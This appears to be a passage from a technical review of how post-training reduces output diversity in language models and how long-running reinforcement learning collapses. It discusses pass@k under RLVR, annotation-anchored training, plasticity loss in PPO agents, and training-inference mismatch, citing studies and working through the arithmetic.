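θ(α) = θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base)

θ stands for the model's weights, so α = 0 gives the base model and α = 1 the tuned one. For OLMo-2 after SFT, the error rose from 0.24 at α = 0 to 0.32 at α = 1. The model sampled even worse when the update was scaled beyond its trained size, with an error of 0.41 at α = 1.25. Shrinking the update could reduce the error, but it would also remove some of what the model had learned about following instructions.

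As with text-davinci-002, a user can't undo the change by raising the temperature. For some targets, GPT-4o's top two options differed by 14 nats in log-probability, so the less likely one had a probability below one in a million. A 70/30 split between them would require a temperature of 14/ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, but OpenAI's limit is 2. Excluding the most common answer doesn't help much either. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

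GPT-4o's error across the five targets was between 0.43 and 0.52 when it gave one answer at a time and 0.03 when it described the distribution. Post-training had left the information intact but changed how the model chooses a single answer, and users have to work around this change.

### Rare words in a million poems

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) looked for unused variety on a larger scale. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects, had 19 open models write a request for each combination, and gave all 70,680 requests to 16 of those models, which produced about 1.1 million poems.

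The poems were repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Some repetition was specific to one model family. Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%.

The models also used many rare words and rhymes. Counting only rhymes at most two lines apart, each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, and one rhymed 6,929. But each model's most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of its rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness, because the models can write diverse poems but mostly don't. They say the models approach human diversity when a request is especially unusual, and advise users to ask for something specific.

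The evidence for that last claim is thin because they did not sort the requests by rarity or compare rare ones with common ones. Haiku were the most alike, with an average overlap of 0.159 between the content words of two poems on the same subject, and couplets were the least alike, at 0.082, but this is a difference between forms, not between common and unusual requests. A large total vocabulary also comes partly from the 248 subjects, since a poem about prison needs different words from one about the sea, so it doesn't show that a model would use many different words if given the same request a hundred times.

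A study of character names by Mozo Quesada and colleagues gives better evidence that models can produce more variety than they do. They generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models and measured how often two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name. Banning the most overused names mostly led the models to overuse others, much as GPT-4o moved from 42 to 37. It also more than halved the share of generated names that appear in civil registries.

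Separating naming from writing worked. The model wrote a story with placeholders and then proposed five sets of names with probabilities. A program chose among the sets and penalized names that the model had already used too often. The chance of a shared name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, while the share of registered names stayed close to its original level. Asking for several sets produced most of the gain even without the penalty, so the models could produce plenty of ordinary names.

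Prompting recovers less diversity in whole stories. Springer and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to brainstorm ideas before writing, or to write several different stories in one conversation. Writing several stories together increased variety the most, but the results were still much less varied than the base models' stories.

### Annotated training data

Springer and colleagues' remedy is to separate the choice of what to write about from the writing itself. Let x be the prompt, y the answer, and z a short description of the answer's content. They want the finished model to follow

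P(y|x) = Σ_z R(z|x) Q(y|x, z)

where R is the distribution of content learned in pretraining and Q is the way of answering learned in post-training. Ordinary SFT replaces both parts with those of the fine-tuning data. Annotation-anchored training tries to replace only Q:

1. Before pretraining, a language model labels each passage with tags for such things as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to write the tags and then the passage.
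2. In SFT, each example contains a prompt, tags and an answer. The program computes the loss almost entirely on the answer, so the examples do not directly teach the model which tags to prefer.
3. When someone uses the model, it writes tags before its answer, and the user sees only the answer.

They pretrained small models from scratch and measured the variety of their stories as the average entropy of eight features, such as the main character's name and the location. The last column shows how much of the gap between the base model and standard SFT the method closed:

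| Parameters | Base model | Standard SFT | Annotation-anchored | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Performance on other tasks stayed about the same. The 2.5-billion-parameter model solved 36.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 35.4% after standard SFT. On a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, it averaged 62.3%, compared with 62.4% after standard SFT. In the experiment with restricted training sets, the annotated model was also much less sensitive to how narrow the fine-tuning stories were.

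When the 2.5-billion-parameter model wrote its story without tags, its diversity score dropped from 8.30 to 7.01, close to that of standard SFT. The same weights could produce narrow or varied stories, depending on whether the model generated subject tags first. But adding tags only during SFT left diversity close to that of standard SFT, so developers can't simply apply the method to a model they have already pretrained.

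The measured gain may also be somewhat overstated. The same Qwen3 model wrote the tags, labelled the features of the finished stories and judged their quality, and several of those features, such as location, closely match the tags. Annotation also adds to the cost of pretraining. Springer and colleagues' largest model was trained on only 50 billion tokens, compared with about 6 trillion for Olmo 3.

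## Reasoning models find the right answer more often and fewer distinct solutions

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. RLVR can make them much more accurate, but it often narrows the range of correct solutions they produce. A trained model may also stop solving some problems that its base model solved occasionally. This loss shows up in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

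### Why pass@k curves cross

Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.05. After RLVR, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0. The average pass@k over the two problems is:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the fifth.

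It is hard to tell by experiment whether a model can no longer solve a problem or solves it only rarely. If the trained model solved the second problem with probability 0.001 instead of 0, it would have only a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and it would need about 3,000 attempts to raise that chance to 95%.

### Base models ahead at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossover in many open models. In mathematics, they mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO. They used six benchmarks and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark,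 the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in coding and in mathematics problems with images.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from a set called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others. All figures are percentages:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
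|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the test problems, the first 150 steps produced 15 of the 18 points gained at pass@1 and less than one of the five points lost at pass@256. The rest of the training added only three points at pass@1 and accounted for more than four of the points lost at pass@256, so stopping early may avoid most of the loss. Another algorithm, Reinforce++, ended slightly above the base model at pass@256 on all three problem sets in the comparison.

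The trained models could solve few problems that their base models could not. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ways to reason. In support, they show that the base model assigns fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers. They checked this on only two problems, so this evidence is weak support for a claim about all reasoning.

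Lower entropy explains part of the loss. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but pass@k stayed below the base model's. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, beat its base model at every k tested.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

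At large k, a model can get credit for a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses from that range would include the right answer 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as a success only if the reasoning is also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each chain of reasoning several times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva.

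They also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. The proof covers only the training problems, so it does not guarantee an improvement on others. The reward also removes faulty reasoning slowly. In their training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still relied on faulty reasoning.

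Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. These are small samples from a smaller model than the one Wen and colleagues studied, so both groups' results can be right. Lucky guesses can't explain the crossover in coding, though, because a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a guess.

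### Longer and broader training

Another reply is that the early experiments trained models too briefly and on too narrow a range of problems. Wen and colleagues describe two studies that suggest this. Liu and colleagues found new patterns of reasoning after RLVR but also a loss in pass@k, while Chen and colleagues reported gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that presents problems in a planned order.

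*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests that RLVR lets a model solve some new problems but makes it fail on others it could solve before, so overall pass@256 can still fall. The paper counts a problem as unsolved if all 256 attempts fail. Some of the newly solved problems became unsolved again later in training.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but this wasn't a hard test because it solved them 23.5% of the time on a single random sample. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting, and finds that sustained training also modestly improves reasoning.

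RLVR can also produce a net gain in the problems a model solves within 64 attempts. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reports that in the Olmo 3 family, average pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 78.4% to 82.8% in the RLVR stage, and pass@1 rose from 50.8% to 61.3%.

As of 2026, it is hard to defend the claim that RLVR never lets a model solve problems that its base model can't solve in a few hundred attempts. It is mostly unknown whether the base model would have solved those problems in 100,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues' main finding, that pass@k can fall while accuracy rises, has held up, but whether pass@k falls depends on the starting model, the training data and the length of training.

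### The loss can start in supervised fine-tuning

Yue and colleagues' mathematics models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Many other models go through SFT first, and pass@k can start falling during that stage. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on worked mathematics solutions for ten passes through the data. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. Late in training, Gemma-2-2B's 100 answers to a GSM8K problem had largely converged on one line of reasoning.

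A related workshop paper, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), reports that pass@k did not recover after reinforcement learning. The effect was milder when Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a more varied set of 114,000 examples. Its pass@k grew more slowly late in training but didn't fall.

Dang and colleagues also derive a relation between pass@1 and pass@k. Let ρ be a model's pass@1 on a given problem. Averaging over problems gives, for k of at least 2,

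E[pass@k] ≤ 1 − (E[1 − ρ]² + Var(ρ))^(k/2)

The upper bound on pass@k falls if the average error rate rises or if accuracy varies more from problem to problem. The paper calls this a bias–variance trade-off and argues that SFT reduces the average error rate but makes accuracy vary more between problems.

The formula is exact at k = 2, where it gives 0.30 for the base model in the example above and 0.495 for the trained one. At k = 64, the limit is above 0.9999 for both models, but the trained model's actual pass@64 is 0.5, so the formula can't explain the drop at large k.

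The intuition is still sound, because uneven accuracy across problems lowers pass@k for a given average accuracy. Accuracy is most uneven when a model repeats one guess per problem, since it then gets each problem right either every time or never.

Their remedy is to average the weights of an early SFT checkpoint with those of a late one. The combined model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. It also reached higher accuracy with less data in subsequent reinforcement learning. They tested this only on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

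### Where solutions disappear

Zhou and Li measured both pass@k and the variety of correct solutions with Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 with 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution, so researchers can calculate the exact share that a model finds, called its coverage.

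They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also tested checkpoints from someone else's GRPO run, which started from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They sampled 320 answers per problem. All figures are percentages:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
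| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

Coverage fell by 67% in the PPO run and 43% in the GRPO run. The 67% is a fall from the peak at step 50. The untrained model had even lower coverage than the final one, because it rarely wrote an answer in the required format. Training first taught it the format, which brought many solutions within reach, and then narrowed it. (The paper says that pass@1 rose more than fiftyfold between steps 50 and 275, but by its own figures the increase was less than sixfold.)

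Coverage fell from 56% to 29% even on the 58 problems that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275. At step 275, the model solved none of another 33 problems that it had solved at step 50, despite 2,048 attempts at each.

To find where in an answer the solutions were lost, Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by a program and measured the probability each checkpoint assigned to them. Over the PPO run, the log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token before the first arithmetic operator but only 0.28 nats per token after it. On average, the early tokens became about 90 times less likely and the later ones about 1.3 times less likely. The largest drop was at the first number of the calculation. In the GRPO run, the log-probability fell by 8.08 nats per token before the first operator and 0.71 after it.

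The model could still finish some solutions that it now rarely started. Zhou and Li chose up to two openings for each problem, such as "4 ×", and measured how often the final PPO model reached a valid solution that started that way. It did so 1.8% of the time on its own and 21.2% of the time when given the opening. Part of this increase is automatic, because the model no longer had to choose the right opening. But at step 50, the model had reached a solution only 11.3% of the time with the same help, so it had become better at finishing these solutions while becoming less likely to start them.

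This fits the feedback between sampling and reinforcement described earlier, since an opening that the policy rarely samples has few chances to earn a reward.

Asking the final model for a different method barely increased its coverage. Mixing some of its later layers with those from step 50 raised coverage from 11.1% to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy. The 37% gain that Zhou and Li report is relative to the final model's low coverage, not to the coverage lost during training.

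Ordinary mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so Zhou and Li measured how much the first calculation varied between answers. RLVR applied directly to Qwen2.5 base models reduced the entropy of this first step by 30% at 7 billion parameters and 41% at 14 billion, while pass@64 hardly changed. In Olmo 3, the entropy stayed close to its post-SFT level, but Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT had already removed most of the base model's variety.

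Supervised training on several solutions per problem preserved much more diversity. A model fine-tuned this way covered 71% of the Countdown solutions with a pass@1 of 33%, while the final GRPO model covered 27% with a pass@1 of 43%. However, a program supplied the fine-tuned model with lists of valid solutions to its training problems, and the GRPO model had to find its own.

### Training on pass@k

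Developers who want a model to succeed within k attempts can use pass@k as the training objective. In a simple version, the program samples k answers and rewards all of them if at least one is correct.

Let p be the chance of solving a problem on one attempt. A small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For a policy with a single logit that decides between a right and a wrong answer, changing the logit moves p at a rate of p(1 − p). The gradient is the product of the two, kp(1 − p)^k:

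| Chance of solving the problem | Gradient for pass@1 | Gradient for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.00000007 |

The gradient is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). Ordinary training (k = 1) therefore concentrates on problems that the model solves about half the time, while pass@8 training concentrates on those it solves about one time in nine. Problems that the model already solves reliably have almost no effect on pass@8 training. In the two-problem example, the base model has a pass@8 of 0.64 and the trained model 0.5, so the base model does better on this objective.

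The objective gives up some single-attempt accuracy, because raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 barely increases it at k = 8. It can't help with problems the model never solves, and at p = 0.001, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer. It also doesn't directly reward finding a second solution, since one correct answer already earns the full reward. The calculation shows which problems the objective favours, but not how much a real language model would gain from it.

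### When lost coverage matters

The loss matters most when a program can check the answers. A developer who runs tests on 64 candidate programs needs only one that works, so pass@64 measures the chance of success. Repeating the same guess wastes an attempt. Dang and colleagues estimated that a fine-tuned Gemma model had a pass@4 of 67% on GSM8K with ordinary sampling, and that it would have been 83% if they could have submitted the model's four most probable answers once each.

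Without a checker, someone has to choose among the answers, so a high pass@k may be of little use. Majority voting will usually miss a correct answer that appears in 5% of attempts if the model gives a particular wrong answer more often. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its practical value.

Lost coverage also matters for further training, because GRPO can learn from a group of attempts only if at least one is correct. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will get at least one correct answer in about a third of groups of eight attempts, but a model that never solves it will get none. The loss of variety may also spread, since *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* reports that it carries over from problems a model has solved to problems it hasn't.

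The loss of distinct solutions may not matter to someone who asks once and only wants a correct answer. In Zhou and Li's comparison, one GSM8K problem was to work out how many cookies a man baked last year. The base model got it right in 59 of 64 attempts, and in 10 of those it worked backwards from the final number of cookies. After RLVR, the model worked backwards in none of its 64 attempts and used the same algebraic equation in 53.

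## Collapse of performance in long-running reinforcement learning

In policy collapse, performance falls and does not recover, whereas the reasoning models in the previous section lost solutions while their accuracy rose. Researchers have studied policy collapse mostly in small networks that control simulated robots or play video games, because it is practical to train these for many times the usual length.

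### PPO on a simulated ant

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to move forwards. The task stayed the same throughout. The average return over 30 runs rose for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode, and it did not learn to walk again before training ended at 50 million. Experiments like this usually stop at 3 million steps, too early to show the collapse. PPO also degraded on two other simulated robots, Hopper and Walker.

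In a harder version, called Slippery Ant, the friction between the ant's feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse at constant friction to both forgetting and loss of plasticity (a network's ability to keep learning from new data). The agent forgot a good policy and then failed to learn another, although it had learned the first from random weights in 3 million steps.

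### What happens inside the network

An agent's data depend on its own behaviour. Early in training, many of the ant's episodes end because it jumps too high. Once the policy runs well, it produces quite different data. The network therefore has to keep fitting new inputs even if the environment never changes.

In the ants whose performance collapsed, most of the network's units had become dormant. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. If z is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero and its incoming weights get no gradient, so it stops learning. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already found growing numbers of inactive units across several algorithms and environments. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that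 only a tiny fraction of units stayed active in agents that played one Atari game after another.

The weights in the ants' networks also kept growing, which tends to slow learning, and their features came to span fewer dimensions. These changes accompany plasticity loss but don't fully explain it. In an image-classification test, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made plasticity loss worse without clearly changing any of the three measures.

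### Why clipping doesn't prevent the collapse

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, looked for the same changes in PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated-robot tasks. They measured the rank of the features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer. The rank is the number of dimensions that account for 99% of the variation:

rank = smallest k for which (s₁² + … + s_k²) / (s₁² + … + s_D²) > 0.99

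Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of a batch of features, from largest to smallest, and D is the width of the layer. If the singular values are 10, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the rank is 2. (Dohare and colleagues' version leaves out the squares and would give 4, so ranks from different papers may not be comparable.)

The rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups (four tasks, each with two types of unit). Returns collapsed in three games and three robot tasks. To measure plasticity, Moalla and colleagues trained each checkpoint to imitate a randomly initialised network, using the same number of updates each time. The error left after these updates grew during training and rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed. Making more passes over each batch of data made the collapse happen earlier, but it also happened with fewer passes if training went on long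 enough.

The collapsed policies had high entropy. Every unit in the last hidden layer was dead, so the output depended only on constants. The agent drew its actions from the same nearly uniform distribution in every state, which left no mutual information between states and actions. A policy can therefore lose performance while its actions stay varied. The reverse is also possible, as in Zhou and Li's GRPO run, where the policy lost variety but kept its performance.

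PPO's clipping can fail to prevent such a drastic change because it limits the change at each sampled state separately. This protects the policy only if updates for one state have little effect on the others. When the feature rank is very low, different states have nearly proportional features, so an update for one state also changes the policy in others.

Moalla and colleagues analyse an extreme case with a single live feature φ and two actions. The probability of the first action is

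π(a|s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d φ(s)))

where d is the difference between the two actions' weights. Suppose that φ is 1 in state x and 2 in state y, that d starts at 0, and that the action did well in both states. Both probabilities start at 0.5, so clipping with the usual limit of 20% should stop them at 0.6. State y reaches this limit when d is 0.20 and contributes nothing more. But state x keeps pushing d up to 0.41, and by then the action's probability in y is 0.69. If φ were 5 in state y, it would reach 0.88.

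In the Atari runs, probabilities moved far past the clipping limits around the time of the collapse. Moalla and colleagues found no clear relation between the rank and these violations while the rank was still high, so they claim a causal link mainly for the period around the collapse.

Proximal feature optimization (PFO) penalizes the squared change in the last hidden layer's inputs between the policy that collected the data and the updated one. It raised the rank of the features, reduced the number of dead units and prevented performance from collapsing in the games Phoenix and NameThisGame. This supports the idea that the features matter, but the penalty also slows changes to the policy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

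### When the environment changes

In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents in rounds. In each round, an agent collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in 100 small mazes. Between rounds, Juliani and Ash shuffled the input pixels, replaced the mazes or added new ones. They compared agents that kept their weights with agents that started each round from random weights.

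Agents that kept their weights got worse from round to round when the pixels or the mazes changed. The decline on new mazes is surprising because they came from the same distribution as the old ones. When new mazes were added to the old ones, earlier training helped somewhat on the training mazes, but the agents did worse on unseen mazes than agents that had started from scratch.

Agents with larger weights and more dead units tended to have lower returns. In a regression on five measures, weight size still predicted training returns, but the number of dead units did not. Dead units may therefore be partly a by-product of large weights.

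### Shrinking variance in Gaussian policies

Robots often need continuous actions, such as the torque at a joint. PPO usually draws these from a Gaussian distribution:

a = μ(s) + σξ

The policy's action is μ(s) + σξ, where μ(s) is the mean action computed by the network, ξ is standard random noise, and σ sets how widely the actions vary. The entropy of each action is ln σ plus a constant, so a shrinking σ directly reduces variety. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, connect this reduction to loss of plasticity.

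The gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ², or ξ/σ. A typical sample therefore produces a gradient ten times as large at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 1. Grieco and colleagues prove three results about PPO's objective as σ approaches zero:

- The expected size of the gradient grows at least as fast as 1/σ.
- The largest curvature, called the sharpness, grows at least as fast as 1/σ². Simple gradient descent can become unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, so a tenfold fall in σ can cut the largest stable learning rate a hundredfold.
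- Nearly all the curvature ends up in at most n × N directions, where n is the number of action dimensions and N is the batch size.

The derivations of the two growth rates assume that σ changes little during an update and that some other quantities, such as the mean's sensitivity to the weights, don't shrink as σ does. Grieco and colleagues checked two of the constants in a simulated robot-arm task but had no efficient way to estimate two others. The limit in the third result is also very loose. With seven joints and their batches of 24,576 samples, it is about 172,000 directions, so it doesn't restrict a network with fewer parameters than that. None of the theorems shows that σ must shrink, or that large gradients and sharp curvature cause plasticity loss.

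On Slippery Ant, σ collapsed together with the returns under standard PPO, while the repairs that worked best kept σ higher. Grieco and colleagues then ran standard PPO with σ set to the values from a run that used one of those repairs, a penalty on large weights. The returns were about as good as with the penalty, which is good evidence that σ has a causal role on this benchmark.

In another run, σ shrank as it does under standard PPO, but the learning rate fell in proportion to σ². Although the policy lost its variety, its returns did not collapse. It adapted poorly, however, and returns stalled slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for other methods.

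Grieco and colleagues say that σ alone can explain why the repairs work. One benchmark is too little evidence for that conclusion, and σ can't explain the collapse of Moalla and colleagues' Atari agents, which had discrete actions, no σ and high entropy.

They also locked one joint of a simulated robot arm after training and let the policy adapt. Resetting σ to its initial value helped a great deal. On a real arm, a policy trained with the reset averaged 0.045 over 50 targets, and the best policy without it scored −0.009, but they tested only one policy per method. A larger σ also makes an agent try more actions, so better exploration could explain the gain without any change in the network's ability to learn.

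Low variance in a reference policy can also harm learning. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gaussian policies trained to imitate experts had far too little variance in states the experts had not visited. The gradient of a KL penalty towards such a policy contains the term (a − μ₀)/σ₀², where μ₀ and σ₀ are the reference's mean and standard deviation. For an action 0.1 away from the mean, this term is 10 at σ₀ = 0.1 and 1,000 at σ₀ = 0.01. When σ₀ is this small, the penalty pulls the learner strongly towards the reference's mean action, which may be a poor one.

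### Comparing the repairs

One repair changes the settings of Adam, the usual optimizer for PPO. Adam divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. β₁ and β₂, by default 0.9 and 0.999, control how slowly these averages change. If gradients suddenly become much larger, the average of the gradients adjusts faster than the average of their squares, which makes the updates larger. After ten updates with a large constant gradient, a weight can move by about 6.5 times the learning rate in one update. If β₁ equals β₂, a weight can never move by more than the learning rate in one update. Dohare and colleagues set both to 0.99, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

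L2 regularization penalizes large weights. "Shrink and perturb" shrinks all the weights and adds a little random noise. Continual backpropagation, Dohare and colleagues' own method, replaces the least useful units during training. It scores each unit by a running average of

|output of the unit| × Σ |outgoing weights|

and gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights. Their outgoing weights start at zero, so the new units don't disturb what the network already does. The program also protects each new unit for a time, since its score starts at zero. In the ant experiments, it replaced about one of the 256 units in each layer every 40 updates. ReDo, from Sokar and colleagues, also recycles dormant units but selects them differently.

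The two studies that compared the most repairs for PPO found the following:

| Repair | Dohare and colleagues, simulated robots | Juliani and Ash, mazes |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularization | prevented collapse on the ant, but not fully on Walker | helped with all three kinds of change |
| Shrink and perturb | no clear gain over L2 | helped with all three |
| ReDo | better than standard PPO, worse than L2 alone | weakest of the methods that helped |
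| Continual backpropagation with L2 | prevented collapse on all three robots | – |
| Penalty for moving away from the initial weights | – | helped with all three |
| New last layer each round | – | failed |
| Layer normalization | – | fixed training returns, but not always returns on new mazes |

L2 regularization worked on the robots only when it was so strong that the agent got stuck at a mediocre policy. Continual backpropagation worked with a penalty one-tenth as strong, but its results were sensitive to the replacement rate. The ranking of methods also depends on whether policies are scored with their random noise. Continual backpropagation did best on Slippery Ant when Dohare and colleagues kept the noise, but it scored 20% lower than L2 regularization when Grieco and colleagues removed the noise from the final policies.

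Resetting the whole network restores its plasticity but also erases the policy. Algorithms that store a large amount of past experience can retrain the network on it. PPO keeps little or no old data, so it would have to start again.

Several other groups have modified the optimizer. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) proposes a version of Adam that avoids oversized updates when gradients grow. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) found that, averaged over 40 runs, PPO with a new optimizer, AdaUPGD, kept improving on simulated robots where PPO with Adam collapsed. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports steady performance with another optimizer, AdamO, through 20 cycles of changing video games. Such fixes may not help an agent that has merely stopped improving. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by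 Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) attributes some plateaus to the sampled loss becoming a poor estimate of the true objective.

### Sudden breakdowns in language-model training

One cause of collapse in reinforcement learning of language models is a mismatch between the inference engine, which generates the answers, and the training engine, which computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

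*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, using either VeXact or vLLM, a standard inference engine. With vLLM, the model improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

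They then trained a smaller model with GRPO, which needs the old probability of each token. With VeXact, the reward stayed at about 0.93. When the training engine recomputed the old probabilities of vLLM's tokens, the reward fell to 0.40, partly recovered and then dropped to nearly zero by about step 1,665. The estimated KL divergence from the old policy looked normal for the first 700 steps, so it was not useful as an early warning. When they used vLLM's own probabilities instead, the reward still fell to about 0.4. An update that is correct according to the training engine's probabilities can have the wrong effect in the engine that generates the answers. In the first ten steps of a test on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to that indicated by their advantages, compared with none under VeXact.

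The usual correction multiplies each token's gradient by k, the training engine's probability divided by the inference engine's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

k = p + (1 − p) exp(ε)

where p is the training engine's probability and ε is the difference between the engines' log-odds. For ε = 1, k is 1.86 at p = 0.5 but only 1.02 at p = 0.99. A few very large values of ε can make the exact correction extremely noisy. They are more common in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding difference can change the route.

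Many developers therefore cap k at a fixed value, which mostly affects tokens the model is unsure about. Yu, Zhao and colleagues cap it at 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant, so the limit on ε is the same at every confidence level. This cap gave the best average accuracy of the corrections they compared, for three mixture-of-experts models on five mathematics benchmarks. They also describe two methods from 2025 that reduce the mismatch itself, one by running both engines in a more precise number format and the other by making them choose the same subnetworks.

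*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes as training proceeds, rather than being constant background noise, and reports that repeatedly halving the learning rate keeps the mismatch at a safe level. This is compatible with the VeXact results, in which removing the mismatch prevented the collapse. Smaller updates may keep the mismatch from growing large enough to cause a collapse.

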